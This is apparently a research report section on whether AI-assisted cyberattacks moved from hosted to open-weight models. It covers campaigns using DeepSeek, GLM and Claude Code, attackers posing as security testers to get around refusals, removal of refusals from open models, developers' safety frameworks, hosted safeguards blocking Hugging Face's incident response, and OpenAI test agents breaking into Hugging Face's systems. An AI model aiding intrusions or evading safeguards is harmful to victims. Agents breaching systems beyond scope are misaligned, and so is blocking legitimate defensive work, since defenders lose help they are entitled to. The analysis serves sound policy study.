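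The kind of work also helps explain how GLM-5.2 succeeded here after stalling around step 11 of AISI's simulated network. Copying a union's member records through a faulty login page is a much shorter job than taking over a company's network in 32 steps. In at least one operation, the attackers also gave the model the addresses of a semiconductor supplier's remote-access systems, along with shared passwords for several sites. A score on an unaided test doesn't measure what a model can do with that help.

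The attackers did run into the limits of their models. They seem to have compared the three and switched to V4-Pro to retry targets they had failed to get into with V4 Flash. At nine or more of the organisations, Unit 42 could not confirm any success. The attackers might have got into some of those with a stronger model, so refusals by the best hosted models may still have been protecting those organisations.

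Unit 42's conclusion about old flaws doesn't hold for every attack run on Cairn. Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) reports that Amazon found another operator linked to China who had used Cairn against universities in East Asia from 8 September. The agents spent about 16 hours on a database server and more than six hours trying over 30,000 username and password combinations, without success. They then found a previously unknown flaw in a medical imaging program, and wrote files to the university's server about 11 minutes after they started examining the program. The flaw was a well-known type, where a program accepts a file name that points outside the intended folder, but finding a new example in a live system takes more than running published code.

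The security company Gambit linked Cairn and two other free frameworks to break-ins at at least 27 online retailers, where a criminal operator stole more than 600,000 card records. It isn't clear which models the attackers used in the Amazon and Gambit cases. Cairn is free whichever model a user connects to it, so neither case is evidence for or against open-weight models.

### DeepSeek working inside Claude Code

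Attackers appear to have used a Chinese and an American model together in a campaign disclosed in July. In June 2026, researchers at the security company Hunt.io found 2,431 publicly accessible files on the attackers' server in Hong Kong. Hunt.io's *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek to Target Government* (2026) reports that, according to logs from 8 to 12 June, DeepSeek V4-Pro did the reasoning, wrote scripts and made decisions, while Claude Code ran the commands, kept sessions going and handled several tasks at once.

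The attackers broke into a Thai government system and took employees' names and national identity numbers. They also broke into an Afghan government application that held citizens' complaints, and into two Taiwanese companies. They used a web page they had built to extract the details of administrators at a large payment company. The only activity Hunt.io found against American targets was scanning and half-finished copies of two local governments' websites.

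The attackers used Claude Code, but it is uncertain whether they used a Claude model. Claude Code is a program on the user's computer, and users can set it to send requests to another company's model. Hunt.io calls DeepSeek the "underlying reasoning model" and doesn't report any answer from a Claude model. If DeepSeek answered every request, Claude's refusal training had no effect and Anthropic's filters had nothing to check.

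Deepwatch, a security company that summarised the case for its customers, says that the attackers gave DeepSeek the work that Claude would refuse, and tricked Claude into acting as an authorised security tester. Neither claim appears in Hunt.io's report. Deepwatch's sources include Anthropic's report on GTG-1002, a group that did pose as security testers, so Deepwatch may have mixed up the two campaigns.

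Hunt.io mentions no refusals. The attackers may have paired Anthropic's software with DeepSeek's model to avoid refusals, or because they liked the software and DeepSeek's prices. DeepSeek V4-Pro was evidently adequate, at least with people closely involved. Like the Cairn attackers, this group relied mostly on well-known methods, although it also wrote its own exploit for the Afghan system. Both groups adopted new models quickly. These logs begin about two months after DeepSeek published V4-Pro in April, and the Cairn operations started about two months after the release of GLM-5.2.

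### TeamT5's claim that attacks doubled

TeamT5, a Taiwanese company that tracks Chinese hacking groups, made the broadest claim in August. It said state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and to develop malware, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*.

This does not measure how much DeepSeek contributed. The published account gives no number of attacks, no starting date and no comparison with groups that don't use AI. Attacks might have increased anyway, because of political tension or larger budgets, and TeamT5 might have become better at spotting them. If attacks would have risen by half without AI, a doubling would mean that AI increased them by about a third (2 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 1.33).

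Even that third would be the effect of AI in general. TeamT5 couldn't always tell which model a group had used, and some groups used American ones. A group it calls Slime22 posed as an engineer doing security tests to get Claude Code to move through a Taiwanese technology company's systems. CyCraft, another security company, found that a small business selling hacking tools had asked ChatGPT for help with software to decrypt a stolen database of Signal messages. To isolate the effect of open models, TeamT5 would need to know what these groups would have done if only hosted American models had been available.

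Charles Li, chief analyst at TeamT5, said hackers prefer DeepSeek because it is relatively powerful and has very weak guardrails. Western models are "highly sought-after", he said, but their guardrails take much more effort to bypass. TeamT5 bases its view on scripts and logs obtained from the hackers, which show that they used DeepSeek throughout their operations. A group called Grimfengxi used it to write exploits, and another called Teleboyi used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains.

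Li's remark is the best available support for the idea that safeguards push attackers towards open models. It also implies that the safeguards put attackers at a disadvantage, since hackers wouldn't seek out Western models if DeepSeek were just as good. Price matters too. TeamT5 had seen no attack involving Kimi K3, which is more capable than DeepSeek's models, and believes that hackers find it too expensive to run.

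### Vapor Panda in fourteen countries

CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported the largest of these campaigns on 29 October. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), an espionage group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda began using a framework named ARTEX on 17 October. In 11 days the group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, telecoms companies and American defence and semiconductor firms. ARTEX ran mostly on DeepSeek but also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify.

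CrowdStrike confirmed that the group had been active inside nine of the organisations. A figure of about 140 also circulated. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) traces it to an interview in which the company counted every target that the group had certainly or probably compromised. Nine is the safer number for confirmed harm, though the true total is probably higher.

The speed was new. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that a person at a keyboard typically issued up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. A person still made important decisions and supplied important material. In an attack on a Greek government body, for example, the operator gave the agent a 2022 file containing login keys for the mail server. Apparently nobody had changed the keys since, so the agent could use them to read officials' mail.

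iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that, according to ARTEX's documentation, the framework can connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI as well as DeepSeek. Vapor Panda therefore had a choice, and may have picked DeepSeek because it was cheaper. The planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens in a single intrusion. In AISI's tests of short hacking tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro had cost about a forty-fifth as much per task as Claude Opus 4.5, and at that volume the difference would matter even to a government.

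No source reports that a hosted model refused Vapor Panda. CrowdStrike had followed the group since 2021 and had never seen it use AI in its intrusions before. As far as anyone can tell, the group went straight from manual work to DeepSeek without using Claude or ChatGPT first.

The group behind this campaign may also have self-hosted models, which no investigator had confirmed in any earlier case. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* reports that the group may have run models on its own equipment to cut costs, and may have paid for subscriptions to other advanced models.

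### Was this harm that refusals had displaced?

A refusal displaces harm rather than preventing it only if the attacker wanted a hosted model's help, failed to get it because of the safeguards, and then did comparable damage with an open model. None of the five cases is known to meet all three conditions.

| Case | Refusal by a hosted American model | Route to the Chinese model | Confirmed result of the AI-led work |
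|---|---|---|---|
| knaithe | Yes, at an unknown date | DeepSeek's API | No break-in |
| CL-STA-1238 | None reported | Not stated | Access or data at 10 organisations |
| DeepSeek with Claude Code | None reported | Not stated | Two governments and two Taiwanese companies breached |
| Groups tracked by TeamT5 | None reported, but stricter guardrails deterred some use | Not stated | No count published |
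| Vapor Panda | None reported | Possibly the group's own equipment | Activity inside nine organisations |

The lack of reported refusals is weaker evidence against the substitution argument than it looks. An experienced attacker who expects Claude to refuse may never ask, which leaves no refusal to report. Li's description of Chinese hackers suggests that some of them think this way. In such a case, safeguards would have displaced the harm just as if Claude had refused.

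But the attackers in all five cases appear to be Chinese or to speak Chinese, and for them American models may differ from DeepSeek and GLM in access as well as in refusals. OpenAI doesn't offer its service in China, and Anthropic has blocked Chinese-controlled companies from using Claude. An attacker in Zhuhai needs a proxy to use either, while DeepSeek is the ordinary local choice. These cases may therefore be weak evidence about criminals in countries where ChatGPT is the obvious place to start.

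The attackers in CL-STA-1238 used GLM and DeepSeek, so stricter refusals on Claude or ChatGPT would not have helped the ten organisations they attacked. For break-ins of that kind, the substitution argument is right that a capable alternative exists. Attackers were still using hosted models, though. Anthropic (2026) reported in September that AI had directly carried out or coordinated most of the operations in its latest threat report, whose operators ranged from state services to individuals.

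It is also unclear how much of this harm depended on open weights. Ding and Anderson write that open-weight models attract hackers because hackers can run them locally and change their settings. But in the only case where investigators established how the attacker reached DeepSeek, the attacker used the company's own service. DeepSeek could have refused those requests or banned the account, as OpenAI did. If the other attackers also used the developers' own services, tighter safeguards at DeepSeek and Z.ai would at least have forced them to find another host or run the models themselves.

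## Can anyone tell whether misuse moved to open models?

We can't yet tell from public evidence whether misuse has moved from hosted models to open ones. Investigators have found more attacks using open models since 2025. But companies can monitor how people use their hosted models, while nobody monitors self-hosted ones, so the known cases are a poor guide to misuse overall. The increase could also have causes other than a move from hosted models, such as lower prices or more thorough investigation.

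### Why known cases mislead

Investigators usually learn that an attacker used a self-hosted model only when the attacker makes a mistake. In several of the 2026 attacks that involved Chinese models, including knaithe's, the attacker left a server open to the internet.

Differences in detection rates can badly distort a comparison between hosted and open models. Suppose investigators detect 30% of misuse cases on hosted models and 2% on open models, and in one year they find 60 hosted cases and 6 open ones. Dividing by the detection rates gives 200 actual hosted cases (60 ÷ 0.30) and 300 open ones (6 ÷ 0.02). Open models would then account for 60% of actual cases but only 9% of known cases.

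The next year, investigators find 18 cases of misuse involving open models. If they still detect 2% of such cases, there were 900 in all, and misuse tripled. If they now detect 6%, there were 300, the same as before. The count alone can't show whether misuse or the detection rate tripled.

Nobody knows what share of misuse is detected, and when that share is low, a small error in it greatly changes the estimated total. Six known cases imply 600 actual cases if 1% are detected, but only 200 if 3% are. Even if misuse of open models did triple, that wouldn't prove it had moved from hosted models, because the additional misusers might never have used one.

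### What companies and investigators can see

A company reporting on users it has banned can describe what they asked for and any other models they mentioned, but it usually can't tell where they went next. It may not see everything its current users are doing, either. According to Transmit Security's *Which Open-Source AI Models Are Cybercriminals Most Likely to Use?*, OpenAI has found that malicious activity is rarely confined to one platform or model.

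These reports also come mostly from American companies. In the opinion article *Dark models*, Lee (2026) argues that attacks with Chinese models are harder to trace because the companies behind those models don't report criminal use of them. If so, some misuse of open models can be detected but goes unreported. DeepSeek, for example, receives every request sent to its own API and could publish what it finds there.

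Files recovered from attackers can reveal the use of self-hosted models without a developer's cooperation. NDTV reports that the evidence about one seller of hacking tools came from a public shared drive with thousands of screenshots. The seller had about ten employees and at least four hacking groups as customers, so its carelessness exposed part of several campaigns. But attackers who leave files in public are probably less careful than average. Those who self-host may also hide their files better, so this evidence may understate self-hosting.

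Sometimes the files don't show which model was used, as TeamT5 found. Lee describes a July 2026 attack on Taiwanese government systems in which the security company Dream could reconstruct the work of up to eight AI agents but could not determine which model ran them. Such cases can't be counted in any comparison between hosted and open models.

Files recovered from attackers could help estimate how much misuse is missed by companies that host models. If the files identified 20 attackers who had used ChatGPT, and OpenAI had already banned six of them, its estimated detection rate would be 30%. The true rate would probably be lower, because attackers careless enough to have their files recovered are also easier for OpenAI to catch. Knaithe would count as detected if OpenAI is right about whose account it disabled. Self-hosted models have no list of bans to compare the files with.

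Malware that contacts a model while it runs can also contain evidence of which model it uses. LAMEHUG's code included the name of the Qwen model it used, which it contacted through Hugging Face. If malware contains an API key, the host can look up the account behind it. But if an attacker used a model only to write the malware, the code normally contains no such trace, and malware that contacts a self-hosted model may show only the address of the attacker's server.

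### The scan of exposed servers

In January 2026 the security company SentinelOne and Censys, which scans the internet, published the largest study of open models running outside the big platforms. They looked for computers running Ollama, the program that the "Peer Review" group had apparently set up for its Llama model. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting lets anyone send it requests.

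SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* reports that the scans found 175,108 such hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. More than a third appeared only once. About 13% appeared over 100 times and accounted for 76% of all observations, so a much smaller group of servers was available for long periods.

The most common models were versions of Llama, followed by Qwen2 and Gemma 2. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than R1, and most models were in compressed formats that need less memory. The scan therefore mainly provides evidence about models that could write spam or phishing emails, and little about whether attackers run the largest open models privately.

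At least 201 hosts, about 0.1% of the total, gave their models standard "uncensored" instructions to ignore safety limits. This count is a minimum because the researchers couldn't read every model's instructions. According to MEXC's *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* (2026), a repost of a news report on the study, they could read the instructions of about a quarter of the models and judged that 7.5% of those could enable harm, or about 2% of all the models observed.

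Even these figures count settings, not misuse. Someone might want an uncensored model for erotic fiction, and a criminal can use a model with no special instructions. The user may not be the owner either, because outsiders can send requests to an open server without permission. A criminal who self-hosts to avoid being watched also has good reason to keep the server closed, and the scan would miss a closed server.

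SentinelOne gives only a total for uncensored hosts. Repeated scans could show whether these hosts become more common after a company tightens its safeguards.

### What criminals say on forums

Researchers can read criminal forums to see people discuss models that no company monitors. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, searched a security company's collection of posts from January to July 2025, around and after R1's release. The search returned 12,707 threads. After reviewing AI-written summaries of them, they kept 163, from 21 forums.

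Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* reports that, among discussions that mentioned legal AI tools, 52.5% mentioned ChatGPT, 27.9% DeepSeek and 19.7% Claude. DeepSeek had evidently caught criminals' attention quickly. But people who mention DeepSeek may not have used it, and they may mean either its website or a downloaded copy.

The shares also depend on whether researchers count threads or mentions. In the threads Dupont and colleagues studied, ChatGPT came up less than twice as often as DeepSeek. Transmit Security cites a CrowdStrike finding that criminals mentioned ChatGPT 550% more often than any other model, or six and a half times as often. The two counts may also cover different forums and dates.

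In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts going back over 15 years. They found that cybercriminals had mostly adopted mainstream products and that guardrails had some real effect in preventing new harms from spreading. This counts against the substitution argument, since guardrails would have little effect if everyone they stopped could easily switch to open models.

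The study also found that people with little skill got less from AI coding tools than from ready-made scripts. A novice whom ChatGPT refuses may therefore go back to a script instead of trying another model. The study covers the criminal underground but not state hacking groups, which may respond differently.

Security companies' reports suggest different answers. BI.ZONE's *Dark AI* (2026) examined more than 7,400 underground posts about AI and found that over 77% concerned ways around the restrictions on public models. ReliaQuest, by contrast, thinks criminals' more lasting preference "appears to be shifting" towards uncensored open-weight models. It says many will accept weaker performance in return for privacy and a model that behaves predictably.

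Both could be right, because people post on forums about what they need help with. Requests for new jailbreaks from people whom Claude keeps refusing could remain common even as other users switch to uncensored models and no longer need to ask. BI.ZONE's figure also doesn't separate hosted models from open ones, since its examples of public models include the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2.

Flashpoint, another security company, goes further and claims that attackers now produce malicious code and phishing campaigns mostly in private systems, where defenders can't see them do it. Attackers can certainly do this, but it is hard to see how anyone could measure the hidden share. Flashpoint sells information about such threats, which is another reason to want evidence for "mostly".

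Forum advertisements are also weak evidence of what criminals use. Sophos did not verify the abilities claimed for the AI crime tools it found on sale. According to Rapid7, most criminal AI services rely on jailbreaks, commercial models behind a new interface, or fine-tuned open-weight models. A service's brand name therefore doesn't reveal which model it runs on. Transmit Security says Google found that some supposedly private criminal models passed requests to ordinary commercial services, so a buyer might still be using a hosted model without knowing it.

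Some criminals want to build their own cheap alternatives to these paid services. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found forum users sharing techniques and scripts for doing so.

### Counts of uncensored models

The supply of open models without refusals is easier to measure. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 original models, published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, whose makers had deliberately removed the refusals. It also found 8,164 compressed copies, which are easier to run on ordinary computers.

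The share of new uncensored repositories (the pages that hold the files) based on Chinese models rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025. It has since ranged from 43% to 51%. 10a Labs attributes the rise to the popularity of Alibaba's Qwen. People who make uncensored versions tend to start with widely used models, so the rise may not mean that misusers moved to Chinese models.

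The number of new uncensored models also depends on how easy they are to make. In November 2025 people began using Heretic, a program that removes refusals with a single command. People published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before that, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The better tool explains much of that increase, even if the number of people who want to do harm did not grow.

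10a Labs counted repositories, not downloads, so some of these models may have few users. It used GPT-5 to classify them and didn't check the results against human judgements. The count could also fall without any change in use. One account that had published 936 copies has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but people who already downloaded its models can keep using them.

Software built on these models is better evidence of demand. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored model, and classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to 140–188 a month in late 2025. The growth sped up in mid-2025, before Heretic appeared. 10a Labs links it to Ollama's growing library, which made models easier to install.

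Nor does using an uncensored model require self-hosting, since the company Venice.ai sells access to several through its API, including an altered GLM model.

### Downloads and traffic

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that cumulative downloads of Chinese open models passed those of American open models by August 2025, and that the gap exceeded 400 million by March 2026. Presumably only a tiny share of these downloads leads to misuse. If that share were one in 10,000, the number of downloads leading to misuse could double without visibly changing the total.

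In OpenRouter's published traffic figures, the weekly share of Chinese open models rose from as little as 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025 (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, *State of AI*, 2025). Chinese models stayed above 30% every week from 8 February 2026 and at times reached 46%, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*.

Chinese models have gained further since. Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* puts their share at nearly two thirds in July. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* reports that one DeepSeek model handled 65 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November. Total traffic was about 29 times what it had been a year earlier.

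These figures can't be used to measure self-hosting or identify misuse. Yicai Global notes that they exclude use through developers' own APIs and models that companies run on their own machines. Aubakirova and colleagues worked without the text of any request. Their subject labels covered a sample of about 0.25% of requests and used ordinary categories such as programming and role play.

OpenRouter's traffic shows how much customers will switch models for reasons unrelated to safeguards. The Decoder reports that Chinese open models cost 60% to 90% less, and that the start-up Lindy saved millions by moving all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek. If misusers had followed OpenRouter's other customers, Chinese models' share of their use would have risen from about 1% to more than 30%, even if no hosted model had refused them. Evidence that safeguards drove misusers to open models would have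 to show a larger increase.

### Other reasons for more open-model cases

Attackers have started using AI of every kind. Transmit Security cites CrowdStrike's finding that attacks by groups using AI rose 89% in 2025. Growth at that rate would turn six known open-model cases into 11 even if no attacker switched from hosted models. CrowdStrike (2026) reported in August that AI had become part of attackers' normal operations, but did not separate hosted models from open ones.

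Open models have also become better and cheaper, which can attract groups, apparently including Vapor Panda, that had never used Claude or ChatGPT.

OpenAI doesn't offer its services in China, which helps explain why attackers there choose DeepSeek. But this was already true before R1, so it can't by itself explain an increase since 2025. It could explain one together with the improvement in Chinese models, which gave these attackers a good local option for the first time.

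Investigators are also looking harder. Unit 42, Hunt.io, TeamT5 and CrowdStrike published cases between July and October 2026. A company that has found one attacker's AI logs on an open server knows what to search for on other servers.

These explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | Actual misuse of hosted models | When known open-model cases should rise |
|---|---|---|
| Migration caused by safeguards | Falls | Soon after a hosted safeguard becomes stricter |
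| More use of AI by attackers | Rises | Gradually, alongside hosted cases |
| Better or cheaper open models | Falls or grows more slowly | After a major release or price cut |
| Western services unavailable in China | Changes little | When Chinese models improve, mainly among attackers in China |
| Harder searching | Doesn't change | When more investigators start looking |

People could leave hosted models to avoid safeguards or because open models are cheaper, and timing is the most useful way to tell the two apart. But open models improve every few months and hosted companies keep changing their safeguards, so a rise in misuse of open models will often follow both a better open model and a change in safeguards.

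### How a test could detect migration

A good test would begin with a company that hosts a model tightening a safeguard on a known date, for example by adding a filter that blocks requests for browser exploits. Researchers would compare misuse before and after the change. They would also need a comparison group that the filter didn't affect, to estimate what would have happened without it.

Phishing could serve as the comparison. Suppose known cases of exploit writing with open models rise from 10 before the filter to 25 after it, while phishing cases rise from 20 to 30. Phishing grew by half, so exploit writing would presumably have grown from 10 to 15 without the filter, which leaves 10 cases as the estimated migration. Lower prices, wider use of AI and better detection should affect both kinds of misuse, so the comparison removes much of their influence.

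The test would fail if something besides the filter changed for exploit writing alone. For example, GLM-5.3's release in August 2026 made open models much better at that task, so a filter introduced the same month would have been a poor one to test.

A company could get a cleaner comparison by first introducing the filter for randomly chosen accounts. But it would have to accept some misuse by the other accounts in the meantime, and an attacker with several accounts could switch to one without the filter.

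Even with a good comparison group, counting cases may not show whether misuse moved to open models, because investigators may detect too few cases for any statistical method to do much with. If a filter drove 100 misusers to self-hosted models and investigators had a 2% chance of detecting each one, they would expect to find two and would have a 13% chance of finding none.

Researchers would learn more by following the same people over time. They could take accounts that a company refused or banned after the change and look for their owners elsewhere over the next six months, using clues such as payment details, servers and reused malware. Some owners would try other jailbreaks or open accounts with another company, while others would turn to an open model, go back to older tools or give up. Comparing them with owners of similar accounts that the filter hadn't affected would show how many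 people switch models anyway. The results would give an estimate of q, the share of refused users who switch to an open model, which was only assumed in the earlier calculations.

No company could do this alone. OpenAI would need data from Anthropic, Google, and companies that host open models, including DeepSeek and Z.ai. The companies could compare coded versions of customers' details to find matches without exchanging complete customer lists. Investigators can sometimes connect an actor across services even without a shared database, as OpenAI did when it linked the "A2Z" operation to one that Anthropic had exposed.

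Pooled data would still miss anyone who moved to a private machine. Suppose that of 100 blocked misusers, 40 reappear on other closed services, 10 reappear on hosted copies of open models, and 50 disappear. The share who switched to an open model could be anywhere from 10% to 60%, because those who disappeared might have stopped or might be running an open model themselves. Recovered files and later attacks from the same servers could narrow the range by showing that some of the 50 were still active.

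SentinelOne and 10a Labs measured what was available, and Aubakirova and colleagues measured ordinary traffic. None of them tracked the same misusers before and after a change in safeguards. An AI company may have done so privately. The Takaichi case shows on a very small scale what such tracking would look like, since OpenAI saw both the refusal and the user's return.

The evidence that attackers are using open models more is stronger than the evidence that they are moving away from hosted ones. Logs from 2026 show attackers using DeepSeek and GLM for work that confirmed cases from 2025 rarely involved. There is no comparable evidence that misuse of hosted models has fallen, and criminals still discuss how to get around those models' restrictions. Transmit Security expects attackers to combine open and hosted models, which fits several known cases. This reading could be wrong because these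 sources are least likely to include attackers who have left hosted models completely and protect their own servers well.

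## How did Western developers change their safeguards, and what did that cost defenders?

Several large American developers have written rules that let them consider rivals' models when deciding how strong their own safeguards must be. In 2026, however, Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to their best hacking models. Strict safeguards also hindered defenders. In July, they blocked Hugging Face's requests to hosted models while the company was investigating a break-in, so it used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead.

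### What the companies wrote

The rules are in the companies' safety frameworks, which also set their capability thresholds. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) counted 13 organisations with a published framework by October 2025. At least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to the risk of their models relative to competitors'.

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1. The clause, in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers a rival that releases a model with dangerous abilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says such a release could "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards", which is close to the substitution argument. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may lower its own requirements for that kind of risk, but only if it:

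- judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism at the time. OpenAI doesn't name DeepSeek in the clause, and the timing alone doesn't show that R1 prompted it.

OpenAI could easily keep its promise to stay more protective than the rival if the rival's model were open-weight. Someone who self-hosts GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed faces no safeguards, so OpenAI could drop every safeguard except account bans and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk is much stricter, because it depends on how many people would switch. If 1,000 people want to misuse ChatGPT and only 300 of them would turn to GLM-5.3 after a refusal, dropping the refusals would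 give the other 700 help they wouldn't otherwise have had.

OpenAI's High threshold for biological danger compares the help a model gives novices with the tools available in 2021, so later releases by rivals, including Chinese companies, don't affect whether a model meets it. Those releases can still influence what OpenAI does about a dangerous model, because its internal safety group considers the risk from other companies' models when judging whether OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient.

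Google makes a similar comparison in its ordinary release decisions. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google decides whether the risk remaining after its safeguards is acceptable, partly by considering whether similarly capable public models have few safeguards. If they do, Google thinks its own release probably adds little risk. It also considers how well its safeguards work, how widely it will release the model and what harm has occurred before. In February 2025, according to Williams and colleagues, Google had gone further, saying its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025.

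Meta has moved away from judging its models' risk by what rival models can do. Its earlier policy, the *Frontier AI Framework*, set thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario leading to catastrophe. Taken literally, this meant that a comparable model from DeepSeek could keep Meta's model below the threshold, because an attacker would no longer need Meta's. In April 2026, Meta replaced that policy with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which requires safeguards for any model that could "substantially contribute" to such a scenario. For several kinds of cyberattack, Meta now compares the cost and time with what would be feasible without frontier AI, so the existence of a comparable Chinese model wouldn't exempt Meta's. The "uniquely enable" test remains one of two ways for a model to reach the highest risk level.

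Of the six companies Williams and colleagues list, Microsoft refers to open models most directly. It considers how much more a model helps than other available tools, including "currently available open-weights models".

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Williams and colleagues report that the 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. In October 2024, Anthropic widened this exception to include cases where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

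Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to take alone. It argues that society should care about the total risk from all developers, and that if a careful company paused development, the least careful ones would set the pace.

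Anthropic can therefore justify going ahead partly by pointing out that other developers' models already pose similar risks. If it does so when the industry's overall risk is high, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and its efforts to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the decision. Anthropic kept these rules in version 3.4, from July 2026.

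Under the policy, Anthropic plans not to weaken its classifiers against chemical and biological weapons, whatever other companies do. That leaves it little room to act on the substitution argument where a mistake could do the most damage.

### Has any company used such a clause?

It isn't clear whether any company has relied on one of these clauses because of a Chinese open-weight model. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that the situation it was preparing for, in which a careful developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, had not yet arisen. R1, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 had all come out by then, so Anthropic evidently didn't think they had created that situation.

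A company could also use some of the clauses without outsiders noticing. OpenAI has promised to say publicly if it lowers its requirements, but the comparison in Google's clause is one of several factors Google weighs, so it would be hard to tell how much it affected a decision.

Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make these comparisons reliably. A company would have to show that a rival's model had passed a dangerous threshold, that the rival lacked equivalent safeguards, and that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't raise the total risk. Companies already find it hard to tell whether their own models have passed such a threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added stronger safeguards before it had determined whether the model needed them.

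A rival's abilities and safeguards are easier to assess if its model is open-weight. Anyone can download and test it, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, and no hidden filters come with the weights. The effect on total risk is still hard to estimate. Williams and colleagues point out that total risk stays the same only if it doesn't grow with the number of users and if people can't do more harm with two models together than with one. The FortiGate attacker, who used a second model for extra help inside victims' networks, is a reason to doubt the second condition.

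They also point out that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The analogy is imperfect because an airline's safety measures protect its own passengers however many crashes its competitors have, whereas a refusal by Claude protects nobody if the misuser does the same harm with GLM. Their warning about a chain reaction is more persuasive. Once one company lowers its safeguards, several others could cite it to justify lowering theirs.

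### Stricter access in 2026

In practice, Anthropic and OpenAI became more cautious about hacking. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, although none of the four capability thresholds in its February policy concerned hacking. In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached Critical, the highest level in its framework. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI planned to expand access and loosen the cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak, according to the launch page, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026).

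When each model's developer restricted it, no open-weight model was known to match it at hacking. The restrictions are therefore consistent with a moderate version of the substitution argument, in which refusals lose their value only once a comparable open model exists, but also with a complete rejection of the argument. A better test is whether Anthropic keeps refusing tasks that GLM-5.3 now performs about as well as Mythos Preview. It would stop if it accepted the moderate version and had no other reason for its safeguards.

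But both companies had other reasons. OpenAI's framework requires it to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, which gave it a reason to restrict Astra regardless of what Chinese developers had released.

Companies also have legal reasons to keep their safeguards. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to Williams and colleagues, the EU code appears to let companies compare themselves with open models when deciding how well to protect their weights from theft, but it is less clear whether they may do the same for safeguards against misuse. A company that dropped its filters because of GLM-5.3 might therefore be taking a legal risk in Europe.

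Companies have commercial reasons both for and against safeguards. Safeguards cost money, slow releases and turn away some paying customers, but Williams and colleagues note that a reputation for safety can attract customers, partners and staff, and can help protect a company after an accident. Restricting a model to chosen customers may also advertise how powerful it is. With so many possible motives, the restrictions are weak evidence of what either company believes about open models.

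### How Hugging Face came to use GLM-5.2

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face didn't yet know whose agents they were when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The intruder had carried out thousands of small actions, and Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 events. It used AI agents to read the whole log, reconstruct the timeline, identify which login details the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

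The company first tried leading hosted models through their commercial APIs. It had to send them large amounts of real attack commands, exploit code and data about how the intruder controlled its agents, and the providers' safeguards blocked these requests. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) describes the blocked work as malware analysis and incident response (investigating and containing an attack).

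Hugging Face doesn't name the models, say how many requests the safeguards blocked, or say whether its staff tried rewording those requests. It writes of several models and providers, while Fortune (2026) refers to a single unnamed model from a leading American company.

The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. It says its AI agents did in hours what would usually take days. Self-hosting also kept the attack data, including the login details in it, on the company's systems. OpenAI later confirmed that Hugging Face had already begun reconstructing the attack with open-source models by the time the two companies' teams made contact.

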